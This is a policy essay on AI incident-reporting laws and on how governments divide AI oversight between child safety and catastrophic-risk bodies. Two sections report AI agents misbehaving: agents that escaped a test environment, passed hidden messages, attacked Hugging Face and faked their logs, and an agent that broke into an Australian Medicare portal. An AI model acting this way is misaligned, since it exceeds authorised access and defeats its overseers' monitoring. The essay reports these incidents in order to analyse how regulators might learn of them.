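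SB 243, which California also enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have, among other things, a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Because this is a separate law, legislators could write duties about conversations without fitting them to a definition built around mass casualties. But with two laws, each leaves out what its drafters assumed others would handle, and neither covers human-directed cyberattacks.

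Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limited scope, arguing that disclosure and incident reports leave developers room to experiment and let legislators base later rules on risks that have already appeared. That approach depends on the state learning what happens. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

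Other states have added to California's model. New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and in 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California only asks companies to disclose their use of such auditors. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, WXXI News reported. A developer that works in all three states has several sets of duties on catastrophic risk, in addition to any under child safety laws, which is one reason companies want a single federal standard.

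### Child safety in the fight over federal law

People who want broad AI legislation often hope that including child safety provisions will get it passed, because few politicians want to vote against protecting children. In Congress, the measure most often combined with child safety is federal preemption, which would override state AI laws.

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. By March 2026 supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws had failed twice to attach it to unrelated bills and planned to add it to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

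In its framework of 20 March, the White House treated child safety separately. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but said states should still be able to enforce general laws that protect children. It also opposed a new federal body to regulate AI.

In June, Senator Marsha Blackburn reportedly led talks on combining preemption with bills such as the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms new responsibilities towards minors. Her office said the package would displace only state AI laws on the subjects it covered. Meanwhile, House staff were discussing their own children's package, which would probably have weaker duties, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*.

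The other approach was the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies build AI but let them keep regulating how people use it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would face outside audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. SB 243 would probably survive because it concerns the use of chatbots, while federal rules would replace much of SB 53. Those rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

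As of September 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, so neither approach had yet shown that child safety can help a wider bill pass. The 2025 defeat of the proposed ban on state AI laws is better evidence of child safety's political force. Child-safety groups helped defeat the ban by warning that it would wipe out state protections before Congress had replaced them. This also protected the states' freedom to legislate on catastrophic risk, which was not the groups' concern.

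That alliance could end if Congress exempts state child-safety laws from preemption. Child-safety groups would then have less reason to oppose preemption, and laws such as SB 53 would lose some of their most effective defenders. Child-safety bills are also likely to pass on their own because a legislator who can pass a popular bill without a fight over biological weapons has little incentive to combine the two issues. California passed SB 53 and SB 243 separately in the same year.

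Someone drafting a law with child-safety provisions should check what else the bill contains. In the EU, those provisions came with a delay to other duties, and in Congress they came with a limit on the states. A combined bill strengthens protection against catastrophic misuse only if it contains duties that address it, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft does.

### One company under these laws

Heron is a hypothetical company that sells a chatbot that can also make pictures. It operates in California and the EU, has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion and trained its model with more than 10²⁶ operations. In one week, its staff discover that a user has used the chatbot to make abuse images of a real child. They also find that an unreleased model gives a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon.

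| | Abuse images in the US | Abuse images in the EU | Biological finding in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Report the material to NCMEC | Have adequate safeguards, or keep the system off the market | Follow Heron's own published framework and summarise the assessment |
| Who receives the report or enforces the duty | NCMEC, which passes reports to the police | National authorities and the AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries about internal use; the Attorney General enforces |
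| Deadline | As soon as reasonably possible after Heron learns of it | The ban already applies | By the day of release; normally every three months for internal use |
| Penalty | Fines for knowingly failing to report | Up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

Heron must report the abuse images immediately, whatever it thinks caused the failure. In the EU, it also has to show that its safeguards were adequate. If it can't, it can be fined up to €140 million.

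The biological finding does not trigger California's incident deadline, because nobody has been hurt or lost control of the model. If Heron uses the model internally, the state may first learn of the danger from a quarterly summary. If Heron releases the model, the public also gets a summary, though Heron can black out details that would endanger public safety.

SB 53 does not forbid the release. It requires Heron to follow the thresholds and protections in its own framework, which Heron can change. After a change, Heron has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could raise a threshold and release the model before explaining why. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is much less than the €140 million Heron risks in Europe over abuse images, even though the biological failure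 could kill far more people.

In the EU, Heron would handle the biological finding under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. The abuse images also come under the Act but would need different paperwork. In California, SB 243 adds duties towards users if Heron's chatbot also acts as a companion.

If Heron were a small company with a model well below the computing limit, SB 53 would no longer apply, but the duty to report abuse images and the EU's ban still would. A size limit makes some sense for catastrophic misuse, since the most dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models. It would be a serious mistake in a child-safety law, because much of the harm comes from small companion sites and older image generators.

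### Millions of reports about children

American companies must report suspected CSAM, online enticement and child sex trafficking to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, or about 58,000 a day. Companies sent more than 99 percent of them, and five companies sent over three quarters. NCMEC identified more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

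A change in the law can raise such totals sharply. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323 percent from 2024 to 2025, and reports of online enticement by 158 percent, after the REPORT Act of 2024 made both kinds of report compulsory. NCMEC thinks the new trafficking figures give a more realistic picture of how much trafficking was already happening, so they don't show that trafficking quadrupled in a year.

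Reports connected with generative AI rose even faster, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the last figure:

| What the reports were about | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data, with nothing police could act on | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies found in other training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users who made or possessed AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
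| Users who uploaded a file and wrote prompts to try to generate CSAM | Over 30,000 |
| Users who used AI on an abuse file without a written prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| AI involved, but no details of how | Over 133,000 |

Amazon's scans therefore account for about 73 percent of the 1.5 million. Without the false alarms that Amazon later withdrew, roughly 400,000 reports remain, still about six times the total for 2024. Around 182,000 of the reports concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM, which is the most useful figure for judging how offenders use AI.

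The public took months to learn what Amazon's reports meant. Companies mark a report as AI-related by ticking one box labelled "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that a ticked box can mean that a user generated an abuse image, asked for one in a text prompt, or uploaded a known image, or that the company found old material in its training data.

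In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the generative AI box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The *New York Times* presented the total as a flood of AI-generated abuse imagery, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. In January 2026, Bloomberg revealed that none of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated material.

Both organisations made mistakes. NCMEC had known for at least a year that the box was ambiguous. Amazon set its scanner to flag too much and sent reports without the file or its fingerprint. Its AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, about 84 a day, and averaged more than 2,000 a day in early 2025. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said Amazon had provided "very little to almost no information", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was working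 on a more detailed reporting system but that companies would still decide what to put in it.

Pfefferkorn concluded at the time that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". NCMEC's later breakdown suggests this was probably an underestimate, though the 133,000 reports without details make that very uncertain. Companies also overlook synthetic images. Between 2023 and 2025 they labelled just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000. An office that collects incident reports therefore needs staff to correct them as well as software to count them.

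### Rare reports and the Hugging Face attack

California's reporting system for catastrophic risk requires developers to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents. The office keeps individual reports confidential and must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

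Four kinds of event qualify. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury. The second is a developer's loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

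The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first major test of these definitions. During an internal cybersecurity test, agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and left one another hidden messages on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face's servers. Some also faked parts of their activity logs. But a state official told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

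Nobody died, so three of the four categories were unlikely to apply. The fourth is more debatable. The faked logs look like an attempt to defeat monitoring, and the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. The state could still have decided that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But a reporting law is supposed to give early warning, and this one left OpenAI and Hugging Face to tell the public about the clearest warning of the year.

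The outside investigation that followed was limited because OpenAI chose its terms. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Legally required audits might have produced a fuller account. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though he wrote the bill and has a motive to believe this.

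OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the Hugging Face attack the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That description would fit the attack much better than a definition based on deaths. It would also lead to more reports, and state officials have already said they don't want every cybersecurity incident at an AI company to be reportable.

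### The Medicare breach

When OpenAI reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, it found that an internal agent without the usual safeguards had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent had been researching medical spending, and it retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

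| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff see the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, rates its impact as low, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
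| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The safety institute learned of the breach three months after it happened, following three delays that each need a different remedy. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the government took nine days to pass the news on.

A reporting deadline would shorten only the middle one. If California's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to write by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But a deadline starts only once someone notices the breach. At an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

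Faster detection depends on monitoring models while they run. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon said OpenAI now monitors training in real time, which allowed it to warn the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with the dates. A law that sets a deadline without requiring monitoring would reward companies that don't look for incidents.

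Kwon attributed the 29 days to OpenAI wanting to understand the facts first and to its staff treating the breach as a technical matter for technical people. He now thinks it is better to notify people even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting, which the Australian government is considering.

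A security team can handle a report well by its own standards and still miss why it matters, as happened in the last nine days. Services Australia's security staff checked the flaw, looked for further damage and shut the portal. They rated the impact as low, which was reasonable for a website of medical statistics. But an agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to, which was the important fact for an AI safety institute. When the minister's office asked whether the institute knew, the agency's head of information security replied that it did not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the breach.

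### Whether one desk should take every report

A shared intake desk would give companies one place to report any serious AI incident, whether it involved an abused child or a model that had broken into a computer system. OpenAI could have used one in September. The desk would also help with cases that fit several categories, such as an offender who breaks into a school's network to steal pictures and then uses AI to turn them into abuse images.

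The obvious danger of a shared desk is that the volume of ordinary reports could hide the few critical ones. Suppose the desk receives NCMEC's 21.3 million reports a year and 12 reports of critical AI incidents. A filter that wrongly flags one ordinary report in a thousand would produce 21,300 false alarms, or nearly 1,800 for every real critical incident. The staff would also have about 145 urgent child-protection cases a day, and few people would set one aside to read a technical notice about a test environment.

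The Medicare email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and then to people whose job did not include telling the AI Safety Institute. It was not lost in a flood of that kind, and sending it to a larger shared inbox might have made matters worse. The Amazon reports went to the right organisation, which struggled because it could not tell from the form what the reports meant. Either failure could happen whether present harms and catastrophic misuse are handled together or separately.

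A shared desk could avoid both problems if the first question on its form sorted reports by type. Someone reporting abuse material would go to a form that asks whether AI generated the image, altered it or only had it in its training data. Someone reporting a dangerous ability or a model that had escaped its controls would go to a different queue, with a person on call. A report that fitted both types would go to both teams. The company filing the report knows what it has found, so having it do the first sorting would avoid the filtering problem.

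The two teams would still need separate files. Only authorised staff may handle abuse images, and California restricts summaries about internal use of frontier models to officials who need to know. Child-protection reports also have to be shared widely. In 2025, 77 percent of CyberTipline reports concerned users outside the United States, and NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories. But a report that explains how a model helped with a pathogen should be shared with as few people as possible.

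Neither the CyberTipline nor SB 53 would collect a report of a wrong medical answer in Telugu, because it involves neither child exploitation nor a catastrophe. A shared desk could accept such reports, but it would need staff who read the language and a third queue, since one wrong answer rarely justifies waking the person on call. Staff would also have to count these reports to notice when one model gives many similar wrong answers, which would be worth investigating.

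## Dividing mandates, staff and budgets among institutions

A shared reporting desk needs an organisation to run it, pay its staff and answer for its mistakes. Governments have seldom designed such an organisation from scratch. Most have left AI duties with existing bodies that handle crime, consumer protection or national security, and added a new institute to test models.

### The United Kingdom

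Britain has put research on both kinds of harm into one body, the AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. Its research covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The team's work includes AI-generated abuse images, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*.

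The same change removed bias, copyright and freedom of speech from the institute's work. The fact-checking charity Full Fact objected, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The new remit therefore groups harms by intent and covers both abuse imagery and biological weapons. A wrong medical answer in Bengali involves no attacker, so it fits the remit poorly, even though the institute took part in the joint multilingual tests.

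The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its recruitment pages in 2025 put its funding at £66 million a year. Its listed leaders come mainly from intelligence, AI companies, universities and technology investment. Their backgrounds suit weapons-related tests better than child protection, so the Home Office partnership has to supply much of the missing expertise. The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* begins its description of criminal misuse with cybercrime, social engineering and impersonation scams. The number of staff assigned to child abuse would be a better measure of the institute's priorities than its total headcount.

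The institute cannot compel a company to submit a model or stop a release. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has legal powers over online services. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services that children are likely to use must assess and reduce the risks to them, and Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Its position on chatbots has been unclear, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. In a Commons debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

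The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds replied that the institute's pre-release testing had not prevented Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. This is a fair criticism of the system but a weak one of the institute, which had no power to prevent them. The example shows that testing can fail to prevent harm when the people who understand a model work in a different organisation from those who can punish its owner.

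### The United States

American institutions mostly handle present AI harms and catastrophic misuse risks separately. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency, and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

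Child safety falls largely to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and to NCMEC and the police. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they limit companion chatbots' harm to children. The FTC can demand documents and sue but has no laboratory for biological testing, while CAISI, which has the technical role, cannot fine anyone.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump placed a coordinating body, the "Super Intelligence Force", above these agencies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* also lists the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's head of research and the director of the federal personnel office as members. The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express'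 *Who is Jay Clayton?*. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, says the force will also examine how companies report breaches and other incidents.

The FTC chairman represents consumer protection on the force, which is also to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But none of the four named leaders comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI's testers work. Trump also wants the force to keep the United States ahead in AI. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). A safeguard that slows a release could conflict with that goal, whether it protects children or blocks requests for help with a weapon.

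Congress may find a joint body harder to create. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Democrats favoured a single AI panel after the November elections, but incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Leaders of specialist bodies may have good arguments for separation, but they also have an interest in protecting their posts and budgets.

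### Other governments and international bodies

The European Union's AI Office combines more functions than either the British or the American institute. It has more than 125 staff and enforces the rules for general-purpose models. One unit deals with the safety of the most capable models and another with regulation and compliance. Other units promote the use of AI. The office's child-safety work still depends on national authorities and on the Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act.

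Singapore based its AI Safety Institute at the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that the government had set up with S$50 million in 2022. The institute contributes testing and research, which helps explain why it could lead the multilingual exercise. Someone depicted in a sexual deepfake needs a quick removal order more than AI testing. In November 2025, parliament voted to create a separate Online Safety Commission for victims of online abuse, with powers to order the removal of harmful material.

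India uses a hub-and-spoke model, in which the IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, coordinates universities and research institutes that work on subjects such as deepfake detection and bias. This suits a country with many languages, because local teams can supply speakers and cultural knowledge that a central laboratory lacks. But in the 2024 budget for the wider IndiaAI Mission, India allocated about 20 crore rupees out of more than 10,300 crore, or 0.2 percent, to safe and trusted AI. Even a good division of labour will achieve little if the budget for the whole subject is that small.

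Ten governments and regional bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. At its launch, members and charities pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, including its use in child sexual abuse. A year later the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits its joint tests, which compare methods, while governments remain responsible for enforcement. It also describes a narrower purpose than "safety", so a country's membership does not necessarily mean that its child-protection agency is represented.

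Industry has divided the work much more sharply. The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, handles weapons and cyberattacks, while the Tech Coalition, founded in 2006, handles child safety. The Coalition's Lantern programme lets companies warn one another about accounts that break their child-safety rules. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to both groups and have chosen to handle the two subjects separately. Legal limits on handling abuse imagery are one good reason to do so. But this separation means that a trick for getting past safeguards in Swahili could be shared with the Forum and never reach the Coalition unless somebody at a member company passes it on.

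| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Child safety | Where the work meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Ofcom, police, IWF | The institute's criminal misuse team |
| United States | CAISI | FTC, NCMEC, police | Super Intelligence Force |
| European Union | AI Office | National authorities, AI Office | The AI Act |
| Industry | Frontier Model Forum | Tech Coalition | Companies that belong to both |

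### The call for a single British regulator

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of the British Parliament, asked the government to replace much of this patchwork. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, called for a single body "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

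The committee's main reason is that present law leaves gaps. Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but none coordinates the others. Existing laws apply mostly when somebody uses a system, so the user's organisation bears the burden even if the developer caused the fault. No regulator can test a model before release or keep a dangerous one off the market. Witnesses also told the committee that people don't know where to complain, and that regulators lack money and technical staff. A single body could notice that similar complaints about a hospital, a bank and a school all involve the same model.

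According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the new body would take complaints, test systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, withdraw unacceptable products, issue binding codes and order remedies for individuals at low cost. The committee also wants Parliament to ban the development of very powerful systems that might escape human control.

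Even so, the proposal would only partly create a single process, because the regulator and the AI Security Institute would both test models. The committee separately recommends giving the institute a basis in law and requiring developers of powerful models to submit them to it. Lawmakers would have to specify whose judgement prevailed if the institute found that a model helped with work on a pathogen and the regulator thought the risk acceptable.

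At a hearing in February 2026, Ofcom, the data protection regulator and the Equality and Human Rights Commission preferred a coordinating body to a super-regulator, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 British regulators have duties related to AI. The equality commission's budget was frozen at £17.1 million, so it could use more money whether or not Parliament creates another body. The witnesses had an interest in keeping their powers, but they also know how much of the work depends on sector knowledge.

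Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, also opposed a single regulator in a June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wants existing regulators to apply common principles. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that one body for every sector might impose uniform rules and lack specialists. Both objections are much stronger against a body that takes over every decision than against a single place to complain. The committee's evidence that complainants were confused supports a single place to complain, but it doesn't show that staff who judge medical devices and staff who judge chatbots should have the same manager.

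Two months later, a second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, proposed a different design in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which concentrates on the safety and security of advanced AI. As Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause dangerous training or suspend a service. This division would let testers report an awkward finding without having to defend a decision about it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had already argued in July for a dedicated regulator because the AI Security Institute's tests were not connected to any regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI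 model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

The government had until 14 November to answer the human rights committee. A commentary by Ludlam and colleagues, published three days later, mentions the deadline but no answer. In a September letter to the business committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. A Cabinet committee can settle disputes between departments, but it cannot take complaints or inspect a model.

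### Why a joint agency may neglect a task

The proposed regulator would answer individual complaints while also watching for rare and severe dangers. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) offers a theory of what tends to happen in such organisations. It studies an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure some of them better than others. In one example, a teacher who receives a bonus for pupils' test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear speech, which the tests don't measure.

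In the model, a worker divides effort between task 1 and task 2. The employer sees an imperfect measure of each, x₁ and x₂, and pays:

wage = fixed salary + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

Here α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for each unit of measured output. Suppose the worker finds the tasks equally tiring, so how tired they get depends only on their total effort. They will then put all their effort into whichever task pays more per hour. If nobody can measure output on task 2, α₂ is zero, and even a small reward for task 1 draws all the effort there. An employer who needs both tasks done may do best to pay a fixed salary with no bonus, provided the worker is willing to do a reasonable amount without one.

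When the tasks compete less completely, the best reward for the measured task is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

- B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task.
- C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring.
- r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the amount of chance in the measure of task 1.

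The most important term here is B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. It grows when the unmeasured task is more valuable and when the two tasks compete more for the same effort, and as it grows, the reward for the measured task should shrink. If the same staff work on both biological weapons risks and abuse reports, a government that cares a great deal about biological weapons should therefore be careful about rewarding them for the number of reports they close.

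Civil servants seldom receive a bonus per case. Their agencies do receive budgets, praise and promotions, and managers learn which work brings them. An agency of 100 people shows how this could play out. Suppose that n of them work on everyday cases and the rest on rare threats, that both tasks matter equally, and that each extra person on a task adds less than the one before. The value of the agency's work is then:

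√n + √(100 − n)

This is highest when 50 people do each task. But suppose that the agency gets full credit for everyday cases and only a fraction w of the credit that work on rare threats deserves. Its managers will choose n to maximise √n + w√(100 − n), which gives:

n / (100 − n) = 1 / w²

| What earns credit | Staff on everyday cases | Staff on rare threats | Value of the work (best = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
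| Both tasks in full | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Rare threats at half their worth | 80 | 20 | 95 |
| Rare threats at a third | 90 | 10 | 89 |
| Rare threats not at all | 100 | 0 | 71 |
| Everyday cases at half their worth | 20 | 80 | 95 |
| Everyday cases not at all | 0 | 100 | 71 |

An agency can neglect either everyday cases or rare threats, depending on who gives its managers credit. A minister who has to explain a backlog of abuse reports every month will reward the staff who reduce it. A national security council may show little interest in that backlog and ask for another test of cyber abilities. In each case, the managers respond sensibly to the people above them. A larger budget doesn't correct the bias. If the agency grows to 200 people and work on rare threats still earns half credit, everyday cases gain 80 staff and rare threats gain 20.

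The numbers are invented, and the smooth curve may understate the loss from moderate neglect. If a laboratory needs 30 people to test dangerous biology safely, it can run no tests with 20, and the value of the agency's work falls to 63 percent of the best result. The curve also assumes that the tasks share no resources, but shared software or translators would make a joint agency more productive than the table shows.

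Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that when work is divided between two people, one should get the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the tasks that are hard to measure. The employer can then reward the measured work strongly without drawing anyone away from the rest. This supports separate teams for abuse reports and weapons testing, but it doesn't protect the weapons team from a finance ministry that prefers to fund whatever it can count. The legal scholar Eric Biber made a similar point about American agencies in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), arguing that splitting an agency can turn a conflict inside it into a conflict between agencies.

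Ministers openly ended the AI Security Institute's work on bias, so the change in its remit is not a clear test of the theory. Neglect is harder to detect because the task stays in the mandate while staff, money and attention shift to other work. Two cases from other fields show this better, though both are analogies. Hurricanes and banks differ from AI models in many ways, including how much experience regulators have with them.

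### Analogy: FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the American government's response to disasters. In March 2003 it lost its independence and joined the new Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created by combining 22 agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, more than 1,000 people died, and help reached many survivors days late.

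There is good evidence that terrorism had displaced natural disasters in the Department of Homeland Security's planning. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in July 2005 that almost three quarters of the department's grant money for first responders went to programmes focused on terrorism. Of the 15 emergencies the department used for national planning, 12 were attacks and one was a hurricane. Another office had also taken over FEMA's grants for disaster preparation. Hurricane Pam, a 2004 exercise, had rehearsed a flood in New Orleans, but its organisers postponed part of the follow-up for lack of money.

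A Senate committee's 2006 report, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, offers several other explanations for the poor response. More than 15 percent of FEMA's posts had been vacant for over a year, its leaders had little experience with emergencies, and state and city officials had failed to evacuate people who had no cars. The storm was also much larger than most. FEMA had coped better with four hurricanes in Florida in 2004, when it was already part of the Department of Homeland Security.

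FEMA's earlier history also weakens the case against the merger. In 1992, as an independent agency, it responded so badly to Hurricane Andrew that some members of Congress wanted to abolish it. During the 1980s it had spent heavily on plans for the government to survive a nuclear war. National security had therefore drawn resources away from ordinary disasters while FEMA was independent. The agency then improved in the 1990s under an experienced director while remaining independent.

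The merger probably made the neglect worse by taking money and preparedness work out of FEMA's control, but it wasn't the only cause and may not have been the main one. Congress reached a similar view, and in 2006 it kept FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security but gave back most of the preparedness work, required FEMA's head to have emergency management experience, and limited the department's power to take away FEMA's functions.

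Hurricane preparedness was neglected once political credit went to counter-terrorism, even though hurricanes were more frequent and better understood than terrorist attacks. Hurricanes come every year, and forecasters had warned about New Orleans for decades. In an AI agency focused on security, a child-safety team could lose out in the same way, even if its cases were easy to measure and it could count thousands of images.

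### Analogy: Britain's two financial regulators

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had the opposite problem. From 2001 it supervised both the safety of banks and how firms treated their customers. Customers who bought an unsuitable pension or insurance policy complained in large numbers, while bank failures were rare. In September 2007, savers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that the government later nationalised.

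The FSA's internal auditors reported in 2008 that supervisors had last assessed the bank fully in early 2006, had given it no programme of corrections, and had planned to wait three years before the next assessment. In the *Turner Review* (2009), the FSA's chairman concluded that, with hindsight, supervision had focused too much on the treatment of customers and too little on the soundness of banks. Parliament replaced the FSA with two bodies from April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers.

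This fits the theory well, since attention to a frequent harm seems to have displaced attention to a rare one. But the *Turner Review* gave other causes at least as much weight. International rules let banks hold too little capital. Regulators and economists believed markets would correct most mistakes, and politicians pressed the FSA to regulate lightly. A separate banking supervisor with the same beliefs and capital rules might have missed the same dangers.

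The Netherlands and Australia offer a rough comparison, since both had separate bodies for bank safety and customer treatment before the crisis. The Dutch government had to rescue major banks in 2008, while no large Australian bank failed, so structure alone can't explain the difference. British banks have been safer since Britain split its regulator, but stricter capital rules arrived over the same period, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

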